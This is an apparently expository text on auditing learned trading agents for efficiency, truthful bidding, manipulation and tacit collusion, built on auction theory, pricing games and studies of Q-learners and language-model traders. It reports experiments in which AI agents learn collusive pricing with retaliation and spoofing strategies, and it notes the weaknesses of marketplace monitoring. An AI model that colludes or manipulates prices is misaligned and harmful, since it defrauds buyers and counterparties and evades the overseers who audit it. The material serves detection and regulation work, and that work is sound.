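# Auditing the Market Behaviour of Learned AI Trading Agents: Tests for Efficiency, Truthfulness, Manipulation and Collusion

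## Learned trading agents and the four properties an audit tests

A learned trading agent is a program that trades, bids or sets prices using a strategy that comes from training, or from a language model following a prompt, rather than from hand-written rules. An audit tests the market behaviour of such agents for four properties drawn from economics: whether their trades are efficient, and whether they bid truthfully, manipulate prices or collude. The auditor can't start from the rules, as with hand-written software, and has to rely mostly on the agents' behaviour, which often fits several explanations.

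Suppose two firms sell similar products and let learned agents set their prices. Both agents charge $1.81 every period, and each unit appears to cost its firm $1. These numbers come from a standard pricing game that *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses to audit pricing agents. In that game, competing firms would charge about $1.47 and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.93, so $1.81 is about three quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

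The agents may be colluding, each keeping its price at $1.81 because a cut would start a price war. They may instead be competing badly. Under the game's demand formula, an agent whose rival stays at $1.81 would maximize its profit by charging about $1.62, earning about 12% more, but an agent that just adds 81 cents to its cost would never discover this. Or the auditor may have the costs wrong. If a unit actually costs $1.39, then $1.81 is the competitive price. These explanations call for different remedies, and the price alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

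### Value, cost and equilibrium in a small auction

A seller has one item, which costs her $4 to supply. Buyer A values it at $10 and buyer B at $7. A buyer's value is the most that buyer could pay without losing from the trade, and the seller's cost is the least she could accept without losing. The gains from trade are the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which is $6 if A gets the item and $3 if B does. The price only divides those gains between buyer and seller.

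A market rule, or mechanism, turns bids, orders or prices into trades and payments. Suppose buyers submit sealed bids in whole dollars, the seller accepts nothing below $4, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and a tie goes to A. A's best response is the action that earns A the most given what B does. If B bids $7, A's best response is also $7, which wins the item and earns A $3. A bid of $8 would earn only $2, and a bid of $6 would lose the item. B cannot do better than $7 either, since it would have to bid $8 to win an item worth $7 to it. When no participant can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is the usual competitive reference point. In the pricing case, the Nash price is $1.47, and the best response to a rival's price of $1.81 is $1.62.

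### The four properties

Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market realises. If A gets the item, the share is 100%, and if B gets it, the share is 50%. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) had language models act as 11 buyers and 11 sellers and measured average efficiency between 36% and 91%, depending on the model and the round. In the least efficient markets, the agents kept improving their offers by a cent and often never closed a deal. Struski and colleagues point out that other studies treat high prices and small, gradual undercutting as signs of collusion, but that agents can produce both simply by failing to reach equilibrium.

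An agent is truthful if it reports its true value. A's bid of 7 was not truthful, but it was still the right bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, A's bid no longer affects the price A pays. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that bidding below 10 can then only lose A a profitable trade, and bidding above 10 can only win it an unprofitable one. A should therefore bid 10 whatever B does. A rule under which honest reports are always optimal is called strategy-proof. An untruthful bid may be good play under other rules but needs explaining under a strategy-proof one, so a truthfulness test means little until the auditor knows which rule applies.

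Manipulation is trading or placing orders to move prices or mislead others, and then profiting from their reaction. Suppose the bidding is open and the seller has a friend call out 9. A answers with 9, wins the tie, and pays $2 more than before. Viewed alone, the friend's bid looks like any other bid. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) addresses this difficulty for language-model traders by examining how a verdict on one request to an agent relates to the whole sequence of messages, requests and price changes around it.

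Tacit collusion occurs when rivals keep limiting competition without any agreement or communication. Suppose A and B meet every day in two auctions, the one above and a second in which their values are reversed and a tie goes to B. If they compete, each wins one item at $7 and earns $3 a day. If each stays out of the other's auction, each pays $4 and earns $6. B could enter A's auction with a bid of $5 and make an extra $2 that day. But if A then goes back to competing, B earns $3 less on every later day. A's reaction is enforcement, a response that makes breaking away unprofitable. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a widely cited 2019 experiment in which two copies of a simple learning algorithm learned on their own to retaliate in this way in a pricing game.

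Researchers disagree about whether collusion requires a threat. The same article reports a proof by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues that a seller who picks prices at random using fixed probabilities, and so never reacts to anyone, can keep prices high against a rival that uses a well-behaved learning algorithm. Neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, replies that this is not collusion, because collusion takes two. If collusion is defined by enforcement, Hartline is right, but buyers still pay the high prices.

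No one of these properties settles the others. The table runs the first auction in five ways.

| What happens | Efficiency | All bids truthful? | Manipulation? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the second-highest bid; A bids 10, B bids 7 | 100% | yes | no | no |
| Winner pays own bid; A and B both bid 7 | 100% | no | no | no |
| B stays out in exchange for A's restraint elsewhere; A pays 4 | 100% | no | no | yes |
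| The seller's friend bids 9; A pays 9 | 100% | no | yes | no |
| A misjudges B and bids 5; B wins with a bid of 6 | 50% | no | no | no |

Efficiency is perfect in four of the five rows, including the collusive one and the manipulated one, so a high efficiency score does not show that an agent would pass the other three tests. The agent may not even be the reason for the high score. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which "zero-intelligence" traders, who bid at random but could not make a loss, came close to the efficiency of human traders, mostly because of the market rule.

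Truthful bids do not guarantee efficiency. McAfee's 1992 trading rule makes honest bidding optimal for buyers and sellers, but it sometimes gives up the least valuable trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the ranges of the two overlap, no trading rule can at once be fully efficient, make honest reporting optimal, leave both sides willing to take part and run without a subsidy. The trading rule may therefore be the reason an agent falls short on efficiency or truthfulness in a two-sided market.

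### Kinds of learned agent

What an auditor can find out depends a good deal on how the agent came by its strategy.

The simplest kind uses tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation, and it corrects these estimates by trial and error. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, such an agent chooses among 15 prices and remembers both firms' last prices, so its table covers 225 situations and holds 3,375 estimates. After 2.5 million periods of practice, it always picks the price with the highest estimated profit. An auditor with the table can look up how the agent would respond to any price cut, including cuts that never happened. The table does not show why the agent arrived at those estimates, and behaviour that looks strategic can be a quirk of the learning process.

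Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so the agent can use far more information, such as a full order book or the prices of many rivals. An auditor who has the network can feed it any situation and record the action, but cannot list every situation or work out the strategy from the weights. Findings about tabular agents may not apply to deep-learning agents. Tran and Yu cite work by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) in which deep-learning pricing agents settled closer to the Nash price.

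A prompted language model has not been trained in the market. Tran and Yu's prompt describes the market in plain words, tells the agent to maximise total profit, and shows it the last 30 periods along with its own note from the previous period. An auditor can read all of this, but it is a limited guide to how the agent will behave. GPT-5.2 wrote of price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and some open-weight models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Restating the same market in a currency unit ten times smaller should make no real difference, yet it shifted the relative price level in six of seven tests of open-weight models. Findings about a prompted agent therefore apply only to that model with that prompt.

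Replies also vary by chance. An auditor comparing two copies of an agent can fix the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random draws. With the seed fixed, identical copies gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls on Tran and Yu's own server, but in 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's public interface, where OpenAI supports seeds only on a best-effort basis.

Language models can also go through reinforcement learning in the market itself, with profit as the reward. Here the prompt stops being a good guide, because the training has changed the weights. Tran and Yu trained one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents:

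- Against copies of itself, it learned to charge cost plus 50 cents whatever its rival did.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Paired with its own copy it charged about twice its cost and did not respond when the copy cut its price.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting, it usually also ended up at about twice its cost, but it matched price cuts.

The agents from the last two regimes post nearly the same prices and earn nearly the same profits, but only those that match price cuts can enforce those prices. For this kind of agent, the training record (who the opponents were and how much weight the reward gave to later profits) is as useful to an auditor as the prompt, though someone outside the firm may have neither.

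### Who audits, and to decide what

A developer audits an agent to decide whether to release it, retrain it or rewrite its prompt. Developers have the best access, since they can copy the agent together with its test market, fix the seeds and change the objective to see what happens. But their incentives, or at least their customers', are worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, notes that successful collusion profits the firms whose agents collude, and concludes that the marketplace's shared terms must require controls on individual agents.

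An exchange or online platform decides whom to admit, whom to suspend and whether to change the market rule. It sees every participant's orders or prices, which no single developer does, but it usually cannot see inside the agents. In the framework's worked example, the marketplace first relies on firms to monitor their agents' written reasoning and report signs of collusion. If that fails, the marketplace looks for matching price rises across sellers and automatically suspends the agents involved. The opening case shows the weakness of this second check, since a rise in everyone's costs also produces matching price rises.

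A regulator has to decide whether anyone broke a rule and what remedy fits, often after the fact and from records alone. Competition law has traditionally looked for an explicit agreement, but learning algorithms can collude without one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that such agents should pass certification before they make market decisions. It also gives the main objection, which is that collusion in the laboratory may be an artefact of very simple markets and may not survive among many firms in changing conditions. This objection applies to test markets run by developers as well as those run by regulators.

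*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) observes that agents rarely settle at a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game when a model includes the structural features of an actual power market, so their failure to reach one is not evidence for or against collusion.

### Deployment in late 2026

Retail trading has adopted AI agents fastest. In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models and trade on plain-English instructions. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put its customer base at roughly 29 million. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. Robinhood (2026) said that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents since May and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, a count of tool uses rather than trades. Its new agents ask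 the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Professional traders are less enthusiastic, and those in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that banks' claims of AI adoption rest on no clear definition. On pricing, Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, cite a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries, in which 41% said they used AI software for market intelligence, including competitors' prices, and 28% for real-time price optimisation. These figures cover software that only advises a human as well as software that sets the price, and it remains unclear how many retailers let AI help set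 prices at all.

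## Why theory about rational bidders does not predict learned agents

Auction theory predicts how rational bidders will behave under a given market rule. These predictions fail for learned agents in at least four ways, and in each case an auditor has to measure behaviour they could otherwise have inferred from the rule.

### What the theory assumes

In the standard model, each bidder knows the market rule, holds correct beliefs about the others' values and bidding, and plays a best response to those beliefs. The strategies then form a Nash equilibrium.

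Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each bidder knows only its own value. In a second-price auction, both bid their values and the seller receives the lower one, which averages 1/3. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The higher value averages 2/3, so the seller again receives 1/3 on average. This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which economists use to argue that the choice of format should not affect average revenue.

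The first-price prediction needs all three assumptions, and software bidders rarely satisfy them. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, point out that an agent buying online ads has milliseconds to bid and often does not know how many rivals it faces, let alone how their values are distributed. It has to learn a strategy while bidding. Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the proof that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game, so simple learning rules can't be relied on to find one quickly either.

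Many learning algorithms do guarantee a weaker property, called no regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by following some alternative rule over the same history. In the simplest version, the alternative is the best single fixed action. A no-regret algorithm drives average regret per round towards zero. If every player has no regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have gained by committing to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other outcomes.

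*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example in which two bidders both value the item at 1 and compete in a first-price auction. Competition should push the price close to 1. Suppose instead that both always submit the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.27 per auction. A bidder that always bid just over 0.73 would win every time and also earn about 0.27, and bidding just over any of the lower figures would do no better. Neither bidder therefore has any regret, even though the seller receives only 0.46 on average.

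Analysts can assume low regret instead of equilibrium when they interpret bidding data. Hartline notes that bids in frequent online ad auctions often move in cycles and do not look like equilibrium play. But an auditor cannot predict the price from low regret alone.

### Learning can settle far from the equilibrium

The best-known demonstration is Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. Two bidders, both with a value of 1, choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each is a Q-learner whose table holds just one estimate, Q(b), for each bid b. After bidding b and earning r, it updates that estimate:

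Q(b) ← (1 − α) Q(b) + α [r + γ max Q]

Here α, set at 0.05, controls how fast new results displace old ones. The weight on future payoffs is γ, set at 0.99, and max Q is the highest of the current estimates. The bidder usually picks the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes bids at random, less and less often over time. All the estimates start higher than any payoff the bidder could obtain, which makes it try every bid early on.

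In equilibrium, both bidders would offer 0.95 under either format (0.90 is also an equilibrium bid in the first-price auction). Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. Revenue averaged 0.95 in the second-price auction, as theory predicts, but only 0.24 in the first-price auction.

Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time, earns 0.65 and stays there. The other now earns nothing and starts trying other bids. If both end up at 0.35, each earns 0.325. That is less than their old estimates for 0.30, which neither has updated since leaving that bid, so both tend to drift back. Against a rival whose bid stays fixed, the best bid is always one step higher, so the two keep meeting again at nearby low bids.

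In a second-price auction, a bidder that values the item at 1.00 and faces a rival bid of 0.30 earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It therefore has no incentive to lower a high bid, and the rival has to raise its own bid to win anything.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. One was that a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the rival does) is easier to learn, and only the second-price auction has one. But when they removed the dominant strategy by setting the price at a weighted average of the two bids, bidding stayed competitive as long as most of the weight was on the losing bid. Letting bidders explore only neighbouring bids barely changed the gap between formats. An artificial push towards low bids, however, lowered bids in the second-price auction too. They also told first-price bidders the winning bid after each auction, which let them update the estimates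 for all 19 bids at once. The old estimate for 0.30 then falls sharply as soon as the rival moves to 0.35. With this feedback, bids rose to nearly the competitive level.

The theory of repeated games allows for collusion, but it does not predict these results either. These bidders keep no record of past auctions, so they cannot punish a rival for earlier bids. The theory also suggests that collusion by taking turns should be easier in second-price auctions, which is the opposite of what happened.

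Whether first-price auctions earn less than second-price auctions depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids, but the same kind of learner converged to the Nash equilibrium when its estimates started at zero and it kept exploring at a fixed rate. Giving the future less weight also brought bids closer to the equilibrium. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten features of the market and the algorithms together over 1,024 simulations and found that the auction format had a negligible effect on revenue when Q-learners had constant values. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which learn the best bid for each observed situation without planning ahead, while first-price auctions earned more with agents that spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

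Auction theory usually assumes that bidders maximise value minus payment, but firms that buy ads for clients often maximise return on investment. Bichler and colleagues show that second-price auctions can then earn more than first-price auctions, even in equilibrium. A fall in revenue after a switch to first-price auctions therefore does not show that the agents are colluding, or even that they have failed to reach an equilibrium.

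### A user may gain by lying to its own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan show that users should not always give their bidding agents their true values, even in a second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. Their agents use multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm. It keeps a weight for each possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight. No agent may bid above the value its user has reported.

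Suppose one user reports a value of 1 and the other 0.50. At first both agents bid across their whole ranges. The agent with the higher value soon learns that bids above 0.50 always win, and it stops making lower ones. Those bids all earn the same, so it ends up spreading its bids evenly between 0.50 and 1. From then on the other agent earns zero whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and it goes on bidding anywhere from 0 to 0.50. The winner pays about 0.27 on average, whereas it would pay 0.50 if both agents bid truthfully.

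Now suppose the first user's true value is only 0.40. If it reports 0.40, it loses to the rival, whose value is 0.50, and earns nothing. If it reports 1, it wins at an average price of about 0.27 and gains roughly 0.13 per auction. The lie also lowers allocative efficiency to 80%, because the item goes to a user who values it at 0.40 instead of one who values it at 0.50. The rival can exaggerate too, so the users are in effect playing a game in which each chooses what to report to its own agent. That game has several equilibria in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other's report stays below some ceiling.

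The first-price auction, which is not strategy-proof, gives the opposite result. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two agents from a broad family of no-regret learners converge, the agent whose user reported the higher value wins and pays roughly the lower reported value. The users then in effect face a second-price auction and gain nothing by misreporting their values.

Whether agents learn to bid truthfully can depend on how they start out. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with earlier work in which all agents first bid at random for a long time and then learn to bid truthfully. The problem also extends beyond second-price auctions. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, 2024) shows that the runner-up may never learn to bid truthfully in any deterministic strategy-proof auction, and that randomized auctions can earn the seller more. A plausible reason is that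 a losing agent learns only if its bid sometimes affects the outcome.

An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the user reports their true value to the agent and whether the agent bids the value it was given. An agent can bid a false value exactly as reported, or bid almost at random even when the user reports honestly.

### A seller can extract more from a learner than from a rational buyer

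So far, the seller has followed a fixed rule. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) let the seller change the terms from round to round, knowing how the buyer learns. Their results cover "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another. Multiplicative weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

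In their example, a seller offers one item per round to one buyer, whose value is drawn afresh each time. It is 0.25 with probability 1/2, and 0.50 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. A rational buyer takes any price up to its value, so the best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. (Prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 1 all do equally well.)

The seller can do better by allowing only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing, while a bid of 1 wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the last 600. The learner has a separate running total for each possible value and keeps bidding 1 at that value until the total falls to zero.

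| Buyer's value | Probability | Gain per free round | Loss per round at a price of 1 | Keeps bidding 1 until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 0 | the end |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | round 1,200, the end |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | round 800 |

The seller earns nothing in the first 600 rounds. In the next 200, the buyer pays 1 every time, so the seller earns 200. In the last 400, the buyer pays 1 only when its value is 0.50 or 1, which is half the time, so the seller earns another 200. The seller makes 400 in total instead of 300. A rational buyer who knew the schedule would take the free items and then pay 1 only when its value was 1, so the seller would make at most 150.

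The seller can take almost all of the buyer's value, which is 600 here, by offering more bids, each with its own switch from cheap to expensive. The seller can do this without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers, with a seller who knows only that they are mean-based.

Forbidding the agent to bid above its value helps but does not fully protect it. In the same example, Braverman and colleagues describe a pay-your-bid auction with a minimum price that falls over time, and it still earns the seller 350. They argue that the buyer looks foolish only to someone who knows the price schedule. An agent that sees prices jump cannot tell whether the change will last.

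A buyer needs a stricter kind of learning to resist this kind of seller. Calibrated regret, which most of this literature calls swap regret, compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned under the best rule of the form "whenever you chose this action, choose that one instead". *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent facing a learner with no calibrated regret earns essentially no more than the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent could earn by committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner respond optimally. Hartline explains that such a learner judges each action by the rounds in which it used that action, so good results from long ago do not hide a change in conditions. In his example, an opponent who switches strategy halfway through earns about 1 per round against a mean-based learner, in a game whose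 Stackelberg value is 0.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse, that if a learner can be led to a calibrated regret of R, then in some game an opponent earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value. It also shows that when the learner has private values that change, avoiding calibrated regret separately at each value is not enough to prevent such gains.

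At a value of 0.50, for example, the buyer above bid 1 in every round and broke even. Always bidding 0 would also have earned it nothing, so it has no calibrated regret at that value. But it would have done better to copy its behaviour at a value of 0.25 and stop at round 800. Braverman and colleagues build a learner that makes this comparison, and the seller can do essentially no better against it than the best fixed price.

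Later work found simpler defences. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that a bidder using gradient ascent, which adjusts a strategy in small steps towards higher profit, can prevent the seller from earning more than the best possible auction would earn from rational bidders. The user also does nearly as well as possible by reporting its true values to that algorithm. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, extends the revenue limit to any no-regret algorithm, provided that each bidder learns a single schedule that assigns higher bids to higher values. The schedule must be expressed as the share of the bidder's values assigned to each bid. The limit holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bidder can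 always avoid paying by bidding zero.

Multiplicative weights is exploitable in Braverman and colleagues' set-up but safe in Zhao's, so an auditor needs to know more than the algorithm's name to tell whether a seller can exploit the agent.

These schemes work on agents that keep learning while in use. A frozen policy has no running total that the seller can build up and then drain, but freezing the policy creates another problem.

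### A policy fitted to its training partners may fail with strangers

When a theoretical bidder faces a new opponent, it forms new beliefs and responds according to them. A trained policy instead carries over whatever worked against its training opponents. A policy trained only against copies of itself, as in self-play, may have no useful experience of other opponents.

If the developer of the first-price bidders that settled around 0.30 stops their learning there, each earns 0.35 per auction against its copy. Against a newcomer who always bids 0.35, it earns nothing, and this doesn't change because it no longer learns. A strategy-proof rule doesn't remove the risk. In the second-price example, the agent with a value of 0.50 came to bid anywhere from 0 to 0.50 because its bids no longer mattered. If its learning stopped there and it then met a rival bidding 0.30, it would lose about half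 of the auctions that a truthful bid would have won at a profit of 0.20.

There is little direct evidence on how a trained agent behaves against an unfamiliar opponent. Bichler and colleagues found that the same Q-learners bid low against copies of themselves but close to the equilibrium against Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that learns only from the payoffs of the bids it makes. Just giving the two Q-learners different settings also raised revenue. These experiments show that the outcome depends on which agents are paired, but all the agents were still learning, so the results don't show how an agent behaves with a new opponent once training is over. Tran and Yu's study of a small language model comes closer, since the opponents the model met in training determined whether it later matched a price cut. To find out how a particular agent behaves, an auditor has to pair it with a different partner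 and observe what it does.

### What survives

Some of the theory's predictions do hold for learned agents. Revenue rose with the number of bidders in all six of Rawat's sets of simulations, as classical theory predicts. Bichler and colleagues found that two Exp3 bidders quickly reached a Nash equilibrium. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium when bidders had private values, but most of the other language models they tested did not.

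The most general positive result concerns pricing. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, consider agents that learn to drop any action that some other single action has beaten in nearly every round so far. They prove that if all the agents in a game learn this way, they almost never end up playing a strategy that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would remove. In a standard pricing game with two identical sellers, only prices within two grid steps of the Nash price survive this elimination. With a Nash price of $1.47 and five-cent steps, the sellers are therefore guaranteed to price between $1.37 and $1.57 nearly all the time in the long run.

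This class includes all mean-based learners and all learners with no calibrated regret. It does not include every learner with no regret in the simple sense, and Nisan and Zerah construct some that reach arbitrarily high prices. Q-learners that plan ahead are also outside the class, because they can pass up a price cut that would raise profit now if such cuts have led to lower profits later. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will also look ahead.

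Although mean-based learners cannot keep prices high as sellers, a seller can exploit them when they are buyers. The guarantee about prices also applies only if every agent in the market belongs to this class, which an auditor of one firm's agent usually cannot establish.

The equilibrium is still a useful benchmark for scoring agents' behaviour, but it cannot replace observing them. Even under a strategy-proof rule, an auditor has to compare the agent's bids with the value it was given, and that value with the user's true value. The auditor also has to record the partners the agent faced and the state of its learning at the time, because the results hold only for those conditions.

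## Setting up the audit: access, test market, reference outcomes and controls

Before running any agent, an auditor has to decide what access to ask for, which market to test in, what to compare the results with, which controls to include and how many runs to make. The same agent can pass or fail depending on these choices, so the auditor should write them down before seeing any results.

### Access

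Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, makes the legal case for testing the agent itself. Courts look for communication between firms because they cannot observe the pricing strategy in a manager's head, but they could in principle observe a program's strategy. An auditor can read the code (static testing) or feed the program chosen inputs and record its prices (dynamic testing). Harrington thinks static testing may work for tabular Q-learning but not for deep learning. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add that reading source code requires expensive experts and could leak trade secrets.

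That leaves records and dynamic testing, with four broad levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Tests this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction records | Read past bids, orders, prices and trades | Price and profit measures, regret, suspicious order sequences |
| Queries to a frozen agent | Describe any situation and record the reply | Bids at chosen values, replies to a rival's price cut |
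| A copy that can be cloned with its market | Run the same market twice with one change | Forced deviations, new partners, search for exploiting strategies |
| Weights and training set-up | Retrain with another seed, objective or partner | Retrained placebos, how often training produces the property |

Even complete trading records cover only situations that occurred, and records differ a lot in quality. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that public market data are anonymous, so nobody outside the exchange can tell that two orders came from the same trader. Spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them, often to mislead others) only shows up in a trader's sequence of orders, so testing for it requires data with trader identifiers.

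The auditor can get the remaining information by querying the agents. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) suggests that an authority could obtain this access through disclosure rules or a sandbox. If both agents in the pricing game remember only last period's two prices, 225 queries to each reveal their entire joint strategy. The auditor can then draw a map in which each pair of prices points to the pair that follows it. Using maps from 1,800 trained pairs of agents, the paper found that when profits were high, more of the paths back to the usual prices tended to run through a single bottleneck, as they would if the agents punished a price cut before returning to high prices. Three such features of the map had correlations with the profit index of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. The method needs no data on costs or demand, but it misses agents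 that punish a price cut permanently. In a three-price version of the game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that it would class as competitive contained a high price protected by permanent retaliation.

Queries are not enough when an agent's behaviour depends on a long history or on its own notes. A clone must also copy that history, those notes and the future random draws. Tran and Yu note that if a deployed agent cannot be copied, the auditor has to use a sandbox replica or compare deviations across similar markets, which gives less precise results.

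### The test market

An auditor wants a test market where the competitive outcome can be calculated exactly, but which is realistic enough for the results to apply to real markets. Simplifying the market makes the calculation easier but the results less likely to apply.

The sealed-bid auction is the simplest test market. The auditor assigns the agent a value, and under a strategy-proof rule the right bid equals that value, so this auction suits truthfulness tests. A double auction, where both buyers and sellers make offers, suits efficiency tests, because an auditor who assigned all the values and costs can calculate the largest possible gains from trade. Calculating what each trader should have offered is much harder.

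The usual test market for collusion is the two-firm pricing game from the opening example. Its competitive and monopoly prices are easy to calculate, but its costs and demand never change and no third firm can enter.

The Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information, plays a similar role for financial agents. In each period, informed traders learn what an asset is worth and place orders, while noise traders place random ones. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and uses it to set the price. A larger informed order therefore earns the gap between value and price on more units, but also narrows that gap. The reference outcomes have exact formulas, but Tran and Yu acknowledge that the model leaves out order books, inventories and multiple assets.

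Testing for spoofing requires an order book, and therefore a simulator such as ABIDES, which models an exchange and its traders order by order. Byrd used an open-source simulator with 1,010 background traders: 500 bid at random around a private valuation, 500 traded on the gap between the price and their valuation, and 10 fast traders predicted price moves from the order book. The spoofing agent profited at the expense of the fast traders. Without them, its fake orders would have misled almost nobody, and the audit could have cleared it. The test market therefore has to include the kind of trader the agent might exploit.

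Nobody can calculate the equilibrium of such a market, so Byrd measured a reference outcome. The same agent ran for 200 simulated days in an "honest mode" that omitted the manipulative steps, and for 20 days in each spoofing configuration. Comparing the two shows the effect of the manipulation, but not how far the market is from a competitive outcome.

It makes sense to start with a small market that has exact reference outcomes, where mistakes in the tests are easy to spot, and then check whether the findings hold in a simulator.

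The auditor must also choose the agent's partners and decide whether it keeps learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the pricing game and then switched learning off. With their training partners, the agents priced on average 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. With partners from other training runs, this fell to 13%. An audit needs both kinds of pairing to detect the high prices and show that they depend on the partner. The test should include the partners the agent is likely to meet, which may well be copies of itself if competitors buy the same product. If the deployed agent keeps learning, the auditor should also test it with learning on, since agents can learn to coordinate again after a change of partner.

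### Reference outcomes

In the standard pricing game each unit costs c = 1, and a firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1)

Here μ = 0.25, and a larger μ would make buyers less sensitive to price. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

Suppose a firm raises its price slightly, by d. It gains about d × q on the units it still sells, and loses about d × q(1 − q)/μ in sales, each of which earned p − c. At the best response the two effects cancel, so

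(p − c)(1 − q) = μ

If both firms charge the same price, the solution is p = 1.473. Each then sells 0.471 units, and 0.473 × 0.529 = 0.25, as required.

A single owner would raise both prices together and lose only the buyers who leave the market, so the condition becomes (p − c)(1 − 2q) = μ. The solution is p = 1.925, where each firm sells 0.365 units and 0.925 × 0.270 = 0.25. Profit per firm is 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The profit index places observed profit between the two:

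profit index = (profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

At the opening example's price of $1.81, each firm sells 0.405 units and earns 0.328, so the profit index is 0.92. A price index built in the same way is 0.75. Profit changes little near its peak, so the profit index is already close to 1 well below the monopoly price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that a price exactly halfway between Nash and monopoly gives a profit index of 0.70. Both measures are called the "collusion index" in the literature, so readers need to check which one a result uses. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. At $2, the price index is 1.17 and the profit index is 0.96.

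The best-response calculation has to use the prices the agents can choose. Q-learning studies usually allow 15 prices, from about $1.43 to $1.97. Repeating it on that grid gives two symmetric Nash equilibria, at about $1.47 and $1.51. Agents that settle on $1.51 are competing as the theory predicts, but their profit index is about 0.12.

Errors about costs do more damage. If the true cost in the opening example is $1.39, the correct index is 0, but an auditor who assumes a cost of $1 would still calculate 0.92. The opposite error was possible in the experiments of *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), where a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level. In a test market, the auditor avoids both errors by setting the costs.

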